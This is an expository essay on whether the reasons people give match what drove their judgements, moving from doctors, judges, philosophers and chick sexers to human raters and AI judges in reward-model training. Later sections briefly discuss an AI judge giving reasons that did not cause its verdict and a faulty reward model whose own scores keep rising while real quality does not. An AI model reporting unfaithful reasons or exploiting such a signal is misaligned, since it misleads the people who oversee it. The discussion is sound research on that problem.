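Doctors are convenient experts to test, because a researcher can invent patients and vary their details at will. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, studied 35 family doctors around Plymouth, in England, who were deciding whether to prescribe drugs that lower cholesterol. Their method, judgement analysis, has four steps:

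1. The researchers described 130 imaginary patients by 13 cues, such as cholesterol level, age, smoking and diabetes. They set the cues at random, so that no two of them were closely related.
2. Each doctor read about one patient at a time and marked how likely they would be to prescribe, from 0 to 100 per cent.
3. For each doctor separately, the researchers fitted the formula Y = a + b1x1 + b2x2 + … + b13x13. Y is the rating, a is a constant, each x is the value of a cue, and each b is the weight of that cue. Linear regression finds the weights that make the squared differences between the formula's answers and the doctor's ratings as small as possible.
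4. An interviewer then showed the doctor the list of cues and asked which way each one had influenced the decisions, and how strongly, from 0 to 10.

The random cues matter because real patients with diabetes often have other problems too, so a researcher could not tell whether the diabetes or another problem had influenced the doctor's judgement.

In an invented example of the calculation, a doctor rates eight patients who cover every combination of three cues: higher cholesterol, diabetes and a family history of heart disease.

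| Higher cholesterol (x1) | Diabetes (x2) | Family history (x3) | Doctor's rating (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 19 |
| No | No | Yes | 21 |
| No | Yes | No | 41 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 39 |
| Yes | No | No | 61 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 59 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 79 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 81 |

Because each combination appears once, each weight is just the difference between two averages. Patients with higher cholesterol have an average rating of 70 and the others 30, so b1 is 40. Diabetes gives 60 against 40, so b2 is 20. Patients with and without a family history both average 50, so b3 is 0. Counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the fitted formula is

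Y = 20 + 40x1 + 20x2 + 0x3

and it is never more than one point from the doctor's rating. Researchers usually standardise the weights, so that they can compare cues measured in different units. They multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its cue and divide by the standard deviation of the ratings, which here gives 0.89, 0.45 and 0.

Suppose the doctor then says that cholesterol deserves a 9 and that diabetes and family history deserve a 7 each. The doctor is right about cholesterol, roughly right about diabetes and wrong about family history, which made no difference to these ratings.

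### What the doctors thought they had used

The real doctors made this mistake often. In the table, a doctor counts as having used a cue if its fitted weight was statistically significant. Evans and colleagues had usable ratings from 33 doctors and interviews with 34.

| Cue | Said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Ratings showed that it did (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
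| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Patient keen on treatment | 27 | 16 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

The doctors erred mostly by saying they had used cues that they had not. They were generally right when they said they had ignored a cue, but it was hard to tell whether a claim to have used one was true. A rule-writer who interviewed them would have got a list of sound medical considerations, many of which had little effect on what the doctors prescribed.

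Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew these risk factors were relevant but could not weigh so many at once. If so, the doctors' stated policies came largely from their medical training, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants drew on common knowledge. The stated policies may also be better medicine than the ones the doctors followed. Evans and colleagues recommended clear guidelines so that doctors would take the neglected factors into account.

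Training does not explain what doctors said about smokers. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, yet 19 doctors said they were less likely to prescribe to smokers, and the ratings of 11 of them matched what they said. Some thought that treating cholesterol was a waste of money while the patient smoked, and others withheld the drug to make the patient stop. Another common view was, in effect, "why help someone who is unwilling to help themselves?" Doctors who were only reciting respectable reasons would be unlikely to have given that one. Another 11 doctors said that smoking made them more likely to prescribe, as a textbook might suggest, but the ratings of only three matched. These totals suggest that some doctors knew about a policy of theirs that an outsider would not have guessed, although they do not show how many individual doctors were right about themselves.

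Evans and colleagues cite research by Kirwan and colleagues as showing that rheumatologists, who treat arthritis, followed widely different policies and had little insight into them. It is unlikely that they described their policies badly because they had no settled policy to describe. In Kirwan and Currey's *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV*, seven rheumatologists judged the same 50 written cases twice, a year apart. The two sets of judgements had a correlation of 0.70, hardly lower than the 0.76 between repeated judgements on a single occasion. The written cases were also realistic. *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I* reports a correlation of 0.90 between doctors' assessments on paper and their assessments of the same patients in person.

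The regression can also be inaccurate. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes such studies as comparing two reconstructions of a policy, one from the person's judgements and one from their description. If the two disagree, either could be wrong. With 130 patients and 13 unrelated cues, if the formula explains half the variation in a doctor's ratings, a standardised weight must reach about 0.13 to be statistically significant. The average weight for family history was 0.06, so many doctors may have used it too slightly for the researchers to detect in any one of them. But the doctors still overstated its influence, giving it a median rating of 7 out of 10, the same as for diabetes, which had an average weight of 0.15.

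A doctor might also consult family history only in borderline cases, which a formula that adds up the cues would partly miss. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, such formulas explained on average 78 per cent of the variation in Irish family doctors' judgements of how severe a patient's back pain was, and 71 per cent for the risk of future disability. The formulas fit well, but they may still omit some of the doctors' thinking. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a plan for a similar study, notes that such a formula can predict a doctor's judgements without necessarily showing what the doctor was thinking.

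### Recognising a policy

People may know more about their policies than they can put into numbers. In studies published in 1989 and 1992, Reilly and Doherty showed people a set of policies that included each person's own. Many could pick out their own policy, even though they had described it poorly when asked directly.

Doctors did less well than this might suggest. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own policies from among their colleagues'. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated in an interview than the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions. If the doctors really held the views they stated, those policies should have been easier to recognise.

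A second study in the same article helps explain why. Thirty family doctors chose which information to look at before each decision. Their choices were in line with how important they said each cue was, but not with the weights the researchers calculated from their decisions. So the doctors may have been reporting fairly accurately what they paid attention to, as Ericsson and Simon would expect. A doctor can read a patient's family history carefully every time, and remember doing so, without it affecting what they prescribe.

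The same could happen to a rater who checks both replies for accuracy, finds no errors and chooses the friendlier one. The rater could truthfully say "I looked at accuracy", even though they chose the reply for its friendliness.

Rheumatologists who saw their fitted policies used them. Kirwan and Currey, in *Analysis of clinical judgment helps to improve agreement*, write that experienced rheumatologists still differed widely in their assessments after extensive discussion and attempts at consensus. When three of them received computer feedback on their own judgements over several months in an ordinary clinic, their assessments converged. Three doctors is a very small sample, but the result makes sense if the rheumatologists had earlier been discussing policies that none of them was quite following.

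### Judges and their written reasons

Judges write their reasons for the parties and for higher courts, whereas the family doctors gave theirs in a private interview. Judges are also trained largely to write reasons well, so one might expect them to take more care than the doctors that their reasons match their decisions.

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. The researchers independently varied the defendant and a weak precedent, which was relevant to the legal question but did not settle it. The two versions of the defendant differed in nationality, biography and attitude (Bownds, 2017, *Decision-making*), none of which was legally relevant.

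The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. Judges upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Their written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

That experiment had only 32 judges, so the size of the difference is uncertain. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) later tested 299 judges from seven countries, including Argentina, China, Germany and India. The effect of precedent was again barely detectable, and the researchers estimated that it was smaller than that of the defendant's irrelevant characteristics.

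These results show that the written reasons left out an important cause of the decisions, but not that the judges were unaware of it. A judge who knew that sympathy had played a part would have good reason not to mention it, since it could be grounds for overturning the decision. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, assume that judges rarely reveal influences they know to be improper. In experiments with serving Chinese judges, they found that irrelevant factors affected decisions and that judges could use a range of legal techniques to justify the result.

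Sympathy could also have worked by making one side's legal arguments look stronger. A judge who wrote that the precedent did not apply would then be reporting an honest opinion, but leaving out that sympathy had made it seem convincing. Newell and Shanks made a similar defence of the shoppers who chose the last pair of stockings.

Legal convention also limits what judges can say. Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, as Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) explain in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*. A Chinese judgment would therefore not cite a precedent as its basis even if the precedent had determined the outcome. Reasons collected from professionals will partly reflect what their profession allows them to say.

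The reasons may still be legally sound. When the law is unclear, two judges can write respectable opinions for opposite outcomes, and an appeal court can assess both. But a reader can't predict from the opinions how the same judge would treat the next defendant. Someone who had learned only from the written reasons would have looked for precedents and missed the defendant's characteristics that predicted the decisions.

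Writing the reasons first seems to reduce bias. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), Chinese judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by irrelevant information than judges who went straight to the decision. Making judges wait and deliberate had a similar effect, so the benefit may come from the extra thought rather than the writing. A third study imitated judges who leave the writing to their clerks, and this reinforced bias.

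Legal experience does protect judges against some influences. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (2020) compared 45 criminal judges and 60 criminal lawyers with 64 other people. Gruesome descriptions of an injury affected the punishments chosen by judges and lawyers less than those chosen by the others, although all three groups overestimated the damage when the harm was intentional. But a judge who resists gruesome language may be no better at saying what did influence the decision.

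### Philosophers and the principles they endorse

Moral philosophers should be especially good at stating norms, because they spend their careers testing moral principles against cases. They know the doctrine of double effect, for example, which is the principle about means and side effects that most of Cushman, Young and Hauser's participants could not put into words. Some philosophers therefore argue that findings about ordinary people's moral intuitions do not apply to philosophers' own. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this argument the expertise defence.

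Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this with several pairs of stories. In one pair, which resembled the earlier boxcar stories, someone saves five people either by pushing a man into the boxcar's path (Push) or by diverting the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person (Switch). People who read Push first usually call it bad, and then judge Switch to be similarly bad. People who read Switch first often accept it, but still condemn Push. The order therefore affects whether people see a moral difference between the two stories, and it affected philosophers as much as everyone else.

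At the end of the questionnaire, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which would justify treating Push and Switch differently. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62 per cent of philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had read Push first. When the order of a second pair of stories worked in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Among people with a doctorate in philosophy and a specialism or competence in ethics, they were 62 and 29 per cent.

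All the philosophers had read the same stories before they answered. Schwitzgebel concludes that their expertise showed largely as "skill in choosing principles to rationalize, post-hoc" the verdicts they had already given. This experiment comes closer than the others to testing whether experts' stated norms depend on their verdicts, because the researchers changed the verdicts and then looked at the norms.

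Jeremy Pierce, commenting on Schwitzgebel's article, objected that drawing principles from verdicts on cases may be the proper way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle chosen this way might well be true. He was worried that the philosophers' choice of principles depended on the order of the stories, which the philosophers themselves would not accept as a reason for adopting a principle.

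The finding about principles did not replicate in a larger study. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 59 per cent endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62 per cent after reading it second, a small difference in the direction opposite to the one predicted. The confidence interval included effects of at most 6 percentage points in the predicted direction, well below the original 16.

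Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the new questionnaire, unlike the old one, asked half the participants to reflect before answering and put other dilemmas between the boxcar stories and the question about principles. Too few philosophers had answered under conditions close to the original for a proper comparison. The earlier result may depend on such details, or it may have been partly a fluke, so we can't safely say that philosophers generally choose principles to fit their latest verdicts.

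Philosophers' views on one principle did differ depending on which version of a story they had read. Some participants read Push, while others read a version in which a trapdoor drops the man into the boxcar's path. Later, 32 per cent of philosophers who had read the trapdoor version said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally better than harming them less directly, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read Push. This is weaker evidence of rationalisation, because the two groups could have learned different things from the different versions.

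The effect of order on the verdicts was much more robust. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two stories equally when Switch came first, and 56 per cent when it came second. Asking people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took but did not reduce the effect in the study as a whole.

The philosopher Regina Rini finds this puzzling, because experts who have taught these cases for years should remember their usual answers. In a reply to critics, Schwitzgebel (2015) notes that philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected than the others. Rini responds that people may dislike describing their professional opinions as unstable, so their reports of stability may mean little. Either way, a developer who asked moral philosophers how settled their views were could not rely on the answer.

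### Chick sexers and a rule that worked

Commercial hatcheries need to separate male and female chicks within hours of hatching, when the two look almost identical. Professional chick sexers inspect a tiny bump inside each bird's vent, spending less than a second per bird and getting more than 98 per cent right. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), they often say they have no idea how they decide.

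In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) nevertheless obtained a useful rule with an expert's help. They interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed about 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in 18 pictures. They compared the circled areas and noticed that the bump there was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They drew the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that these told the sexes apart.

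Students and academics with no experience of the task judged the pictures, and some of them then read a page of instructions based on this rule. Reading it took about a minute and raised their accuracy from 60.5 to 84 per cent. Others who judged the pictures twice without instructions did not improve. Five professionals scored 72 per cent on the same pictures.

The novices were not better chick sexers than the professionals. The pictures over-represented rare and difficult types, and a professional can gently squeeze a live bird to see the bump more clearly. Professionals spend years learning unusual types that the simple rule does not cover. Biederman and Shiffrar did not expect their novices to match professionals in a hatchery, where the work also takes very skilful hands.

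The rule gives right answers, and there is some evidence that it also describes what the professionals do. Novices and professionals mostly found different pictures difficult before the novices received the instructions (a correlation of 0.21), but largely the same ones afterwards (0.82). In one picture of a female, the angle made the bump look convex, and all five professionals called the bird male, as they would if they relied on the bump's shape.

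Carlson showed the researchers where to look, they worked out the rule from what differed there, and he recognised it. Other sexers had come close to stating it, describing males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none of those interviewed remembered seeing simple diagrams of the shapes during training. Sexers also said that they match each bird to one of many "types". A knowledge engineer who had only asked for a rule might have written that down, though it would have been of little use to a beginner.

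### Feedback and cues that have names

Chick sexers learn quickly whether they were right. An expert checks the live birds that trainees sort, and professionals who disagree about a bird can cut it open to find out. One hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. A doctor who prescribes a cholesterol drug may wait years to see how the patient fares, and even then cannot know what would have happened without it. An appeal court may correct a judge's legal reasoning, but it does not tell the judge whether sympathy for the defendant affected the decision. Nobody can tell philosophers whether their answers to Push are right.

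Rheumatologists show a similar contrast within one profession. *Rheumatologist's expertise in estimating risk of developing rheumatoid arthritis* reports on specialists and trainees at one centre who had earlier proved good at recognising joint pain that may precede arthritis. They overestimated how likely patients with this pain were to develop the disease. They can discuss a diagnosis with colleagues the same day, but may have to wait much longer to see whether the disease appears. The study measured the accuracy of their judgements, not the accuracy of their reasons.

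Feedback by itself produces good judgement, but not necessarily good explanations. The sexers had decades of feedback and still could not say exactly what they saw. Their knowledge became usable because the cue was a visible shape in a particular place, which the researchers could name, draw and test on birds whose sex was known. The pathologists behind GARVAN-ES1 had a similar advantage because their laboratory results came with names and numbers. But being able to name the cues is not enough for a good explanation. Family doctors could name every risk factor on the list but were often wrong about which ones they had used.

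Experts' reasons are therefore most likely to make usable rules when the experts get fast feedback and can point to cues that other people can identify. This is an inference from a few occupations, since none of these studies varied the speed of feedback to see whether explanations improved. It would apply to some of the work of people who rate AI replies, such as rejecting a reply because of a wrong calculation, where the rater can point to the line and anyone can check it. A rater who finds a reply condescending may be just as good a judge, but has probably never had feedback on whether the wording, the length or something else gave that impression.

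## Raters' reasons in reward modelling

Raters who judge AI replies probably get much less feedback than chick sexers do. They also write their reasons after reading instructions on what makes a good reply. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the dataset that contains the explainer case, Wang and colleagues told raters to consider first whether a reply followed the user's instructions, then whether it was correct, well formatted and clear. If a user asked for a five-day trip to Portugal with a focus on surfing, the rater had to check that the reply gave an itinerary, covered five days in Portugal and included plenty of surfing.

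Each rater scored both responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose a preference grade and explained it in a free-text box. An explanation that contradicted those ten scores would have looked careless. The guidelines gave little instruction on how to write the explanation, but they included samples. In one, the reasons for slightly preferring one of two correct accounts of photosynthesis are its "style and formatting" and its additional facts. A rater with no idea why one reply seemed better could have written something similar by drawing on common knowledge, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants did.

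The justifications averaged about four sentences, and roughly 85 per cent of them gave the verdict in the first sentence. Wang and colleagues wanted to train a model to write its reasons before its verdict, so they split each justification in two and put the explanation first. That order suits a language model because its later words depend on its earlier ones. But it also makes a justification look like a record of how the rater reached the verdict, and Compton and Jansen said experts never give such a record.

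In the much larger successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions judged over 40,000 pairs and had to keep each justification to one or two sentences. Raters of code had instructions to check whether it had enough comments. If many of them then praised a reply for its comments, counting those remarks would partly measure the effect of the instructions.

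### Does having to give a reason improve the labels?

In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) found that people judged more accurately when they had to support their judgements. The researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version of the task, workers only gave a judgement. In the other, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. The researchers collected five judgements of each of 700 pages in each version and compared them with established reference judgements.

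| | Judgement only | Judgement and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page for experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated these figures, so the improvement came from requiring excerpts and not from their content. Workers who had to find a supporting passage presumably read the page more carefully. Some careless workers may also have avoided this version, since it took beginners longer and paid the same five cents.

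McDonnell and colleagues also used the excerpts to filter judgements. When they kept only the judgements whose excerpts overlapped with other workers' excerpts, combined accuracy rose from 92 to 96 per cent. They also showed one worker's judgement and excerpt to a second worker, who could confirm or change the judgement. Accuracy was 85 per cent with one such reviewer and 96 per cent with four.

A worker can supply an excerpt as evidence for a judgement without claiming to know what caused the judgement, and software can check that the excerpt appears on the page. Free-text explanations are harder to check, and McDonnell and colleagues cite earlier work in which many workers who had to give open-ended feedback wrote nothing useful. Relevance to a search is also fairly objective. On questions of taste, having to give reasons may make judgements worse, as it seemed to in the jam study.

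The case for written reasons in preference data is weaker. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that writing reasons makes raters more careful, citing the HelpSteer datasets. But everyone who rated responses for those datasets had to write reasons, so there was no comparison group. HelpSteer2's raters at first agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.489 on a similar scale to the one in the table. Agreement reached 0.878 after the researchers discarded outlying judgements and pairs without a clear winner. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also attributes its high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers.

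### Training on the text of the reasons

Wang and colleagues also tested whether HelpSteer2's justifications were useful for training. They trained one copy of a language model to write a justification and then a verdict, and another copy to give only the verdict. They tested both on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 tasks in which one response is known to be better. The model scored 84.0 before either kind of training.

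| Trained to write | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then the verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Only the verdict | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

The reasons helped slightly with hard chat, where the model must tell a great reply from a good one, and hurt most with mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues think the hard chat tasks most resemble what their raters judged. They suspect that on other tasks the model was more effective at learning by itself why responses were better than at learning it from people's explanations. Their best ordinary reward model trained from scratch on the same preferences, without reasons, scored 92.7. They warn that the dataset was small and that more structured reasons might give a different result.

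Reasons can also help when no rater wrote them. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, took pairs with a known winner and had a language model explain why the winner was better. They then trained chatbots with direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. To the usual penalty for ranking a pair wrongly they added a second term:

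total penalty = ranking penalty − γ × log P(reason | prompt, A preferred to B)

The number γ sets how much the reason counts. The probability in the second term is conditional on the verdict, so the chatbot learns to explain a preference that someone else has already settled. Its reasons are post hoc by design. In one of the two datasets, the preferences came from GPT-4's ratings, so the reasons could not have described any human rater's thinking.

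The reasons still helped with training. On the other dataset, a chatbot trained without them needed about 9,000 pairs to beat a baseline chatbot 60 per cent of the time, and one trained with them needed about 3,000. Just and colleagues also trained one chatbot on reasons shuffled between pairs and another on reasons with their meaning reversed. Against the chatbot trained on the original reasons, the first won less than 1 per cent of comparisons and the second won 10 per cent. The reasons had to fit the pair and support the better response, but they did not have to be what produced the verdict.

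The qualities that the reasons praise also affect the chatbot's replies. Just and colleagues noticed that replies became much shorter when the reasons mentioned conciseness. On one dataset, the replies were less than a fifth as long as those of the chatbot trained without reasons. This is useful if users want short replies, but a plausible reason that names the wrong feature could change a chatbot as easily.

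Later results are mixed. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, found that training on reasons sometimes made language models perform worse and sometimes made them more reliable, depending on the task's difficulty. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports consistent gains from a method that calculates the penalties for the label and the reason separately. Neither study tested reward models, but the second result suggests one possible cause of HelpSteer2's disappointing scores. When a model learns an explanation and a verdict as one piece of text, most of the training may go towards the explanation because it is so much longer.

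### Training AI judges to give people's reasons

In 2026 two groups used reasons to train AI judges, which are language models that compare responses, write an explanation and give a verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues first measured how often AI judges gave the same reasons as human raters. They used a language model to split HelpSteer3 raters' explanations into separate points and drop vague remarks. Each AI judge listed five reasons for its verdict, and another model counted how many of the raters' points appeared among them.

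One user asked for ads for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit" of 100. The expert rater preferred the second response and made four points. The first response left out the name Tips, used hashtags and ran over 100 characters, while the second left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second response. The researchers credited o3 with three of the four points, a score of 75 per cent. o3-mini scored zero because it praised the emojis and the clear labels instead.

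However, the expert's points can be disputed, because the user never said whether the limit applied to characters or words, or that Tips was a product whose name should be included. A judge that read this vague request differently from the expert would lose marks.

Even the best models matched only about 40 per cent of the human points. Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that measured how well their reasons matched the human ones if the verdict was correct, and was zero if the verdict was wrong. A correct verdict also received no reward if none of the judge's reasons matched. These judges scored 3 percentage points higher on one benchmark, and 7 on another, than judges trained on verdicts alone.

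*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that a judge's reasons matter even when its verdicts are right. In the paper's example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly picks the kinder reply, but gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A chatbot trained with this judge might learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

One study compared two AI judges that were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3's pairs, at 74.1 and 74.7 per cent. The judges' reasons failed to match a reference explanation in 40 per cent of the first judge's correct verdicts and 59 per cent of the second's. When each judge was used to train a chatbot, the first chatbot kept improving, while the second became much worse even as its judge gave it rising scores. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the study compared only two judges, which may have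 differed in other ways.

The reference explanations were also post hoc, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote them. For HelpSteer3 it summarised several raters' comments, and for two other benchmarks it explained a label it had been given. It also decided whether each judge's reasons matched these references, so its own low mismatch rate on HelpSteer3, 5.6 per cent, means little.

Both groups rewarded judges for giving the reasons that people or a stronger model would give. This seems to improve verdicts, but it does not make the explanations accurate about what caused the verdicts. A judge could learn to cite a reply's sympathy while choosing whichever reply has a list.

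### Reasons for choices that raters never made

The original choice blindness studies used faces and moral opinions. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same method on people comparing AI replies. Wu recruited 50 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and had each compare 20 pairs of replies from a public dataset that Anthropic had released for training chatbots. After some of the choices, participants saw a new page with one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per participant, the page showed the reply they had rejected. It didn't show the other reply, and the reply it did show had no identifying letter.

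Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91 per cent), and 39 of the 50 objected to none of their four. Wu then sorted the justifications by which reply they fitted.

| What the justification contained | Number of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fitted the reply on the page, which the participant had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Details that fitted the reply the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
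| Only vague praise that could apply to either | 71 | 35.5% |
| An objection that this was the wrong reply | 18 | 9% |

In one case, a user had asked why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose a reply about how people came to associate the planet Venus with the devil. The page then showed the other reply, which stated that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information" and repeated its claim about the planet's brightness.

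The table is more favourable to raters than the headline figure. Only 21 per cent of the justifications clearly drew on the wrong reply. More than a third described the reply the participant had actually chosen, although the other one was on the screen. These people probably remembered what they had liked, which is some evidence that they had a reason before anyone asked for it, though it doesn't prove that the reason caused the choice.

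The 91 per cent figure may also overstate how many people were fooled. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the reply was not the one they had selected; criticising the reply did not count. In all, 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models did the sorting, and their classifications of which reply each justification fitted were checked by hand.

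Wu extends the conclusion to the labels, arguing that it makes no difference whether some people secretly noticed the swap, because those who keep quiet "produce the same corrupted training signal". But participants had already made their choices when the swap took place, so a platform that recorded those choices would have had the right label in all 200 cases, however odd the explanation. The experiment directly shows that people can give a reason for a choice they never made, but not that their original choices were wrong or unstable.

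Wu also reports that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1 per cent of pairs. This is a better reason to worry about the labels, but those labels came from different people, who may have different preferences. To find out whether a rater's own choices are stable, researchers have to ask the same rater again, which Wu leaves to future work.

Wu acknowledges that professional rating platforms often keep both responses on the screen while raters explain their choices, which would make a swap easier to notice. Keeping both visible is also a sensible precaution for anyone who collects reasons, because a rater who can no longer see the rejected response has to explain the comparison from memory.

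### How much harm wrong labels do

In a separate experiment, Wu measured how wrong labels affect a reward model, whatever the cause of the errors. Wu switched the winner and loser in a random share of about 160,000 pairs, from none to half, then trained reward models on them using two language models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved for the smaller model when 16.3 per cent of labels were wrong, and for the larger one at 32.6 per cent. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scored the preferred response higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels flipped, and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent.

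Simple arithmetic shows why the two measures come apart. Suppose that 80 per cent of raters prefer response A to response B, and that 20 per cent of all labels then flip at random. The labels for A now consist of the A labels that stayed the same and the B labels that flipped:

0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores equals the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's. The flips reduce this gap by almost half, from ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. A still scores higher, so a test that checks only the ranking would not detect the change.

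A smaller gap is not necessarily harmful. If every gap shrank in the same proportion, the reward model would still put all the responses in the right order. In Wu's experiment, however, flipping 30 per cent of the labels also changed which response the smaller model scored higher in 20 per cent of test pairs.

Wrong labels did the most damage on close pairs, which the reward model could hardly separate. Flipping the labels on the closest 30 per cent of pairs changed the smaller model's preference in 40 per cent of test pairs, while flipping those on the clearest 30 per cent changed it in 23 per cent. This is worrying because raters are probably most likely to make mistakes on close pairs. But Wu flipped every label in the chosen group, whereas raters who were guessing would get about half of them right.

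Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, then scored the choices with a model trained on the original labels. With half the labels flipped, the choices were no better than random, because such labels contain no information about which reply is better. But the faulty reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think that the replies were improving.

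These thresholds cannot be combined with the 91 per cent from the human experiment to estimate the damage in real datasets, because the swaps in that experiment changed no labels.

### Asking the same rater again

Ghafouri and colleagues provide more direct evidence on whether labels are stable. They distinguish four kinds of response that a rater may give:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to enter something.
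- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, and it may change with the context.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, for instance when the rater misunderstands the task or does not read the reply.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's real values or tastes, although it may still be weak.

They propose to tell these apart by checking whether raters are consistent. Researchers can show a rater the same item at different times, reword it, change the order of the responses, or compare answers to different items that involve the same value. None of these checks would reveal that two raters mean different things by "helpful", because each could apply their own meaning consistently.

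Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies. They found 44 cases where the same person gave identical replies, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

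They selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so the figures do not show how common non-attitudes are. In about 80 per cent of all 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, the two scores were less than 15 points apart. The classification also relied on the researchers' view of whether anyone could have a stable preference about the content. Some raters may have been careless, although Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

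Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. The researchers compared ratings of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases and by 15 points or less in 70.8 per cent. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, the maximum for harm, and a reworded version at 0.

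Inconsistency also affected the overall verdicts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority's classification of 18.6 per cent of prompts as harmful or harmless. Their appendix, however, describes simulations with panels of five raters, in which 17 prompts changed classification when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6 per cent may combine both counts, in which case removing the less consistent raters changed the classification of a smaller share of prompts.

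It is also unclear whether the consistent raters were right more often. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a topic, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. But some prompts about privacy are more harmful than others, and a careful rater should score them differently, so some of the apparent inconsistency may be good judgement.

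Ghafouri and colleagues concede that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than the other, and that many rating tasks are of this kind. They worry that preference data is unreliable on questions about values, such as whether a reply is harmful, appropriate or politically neutral.

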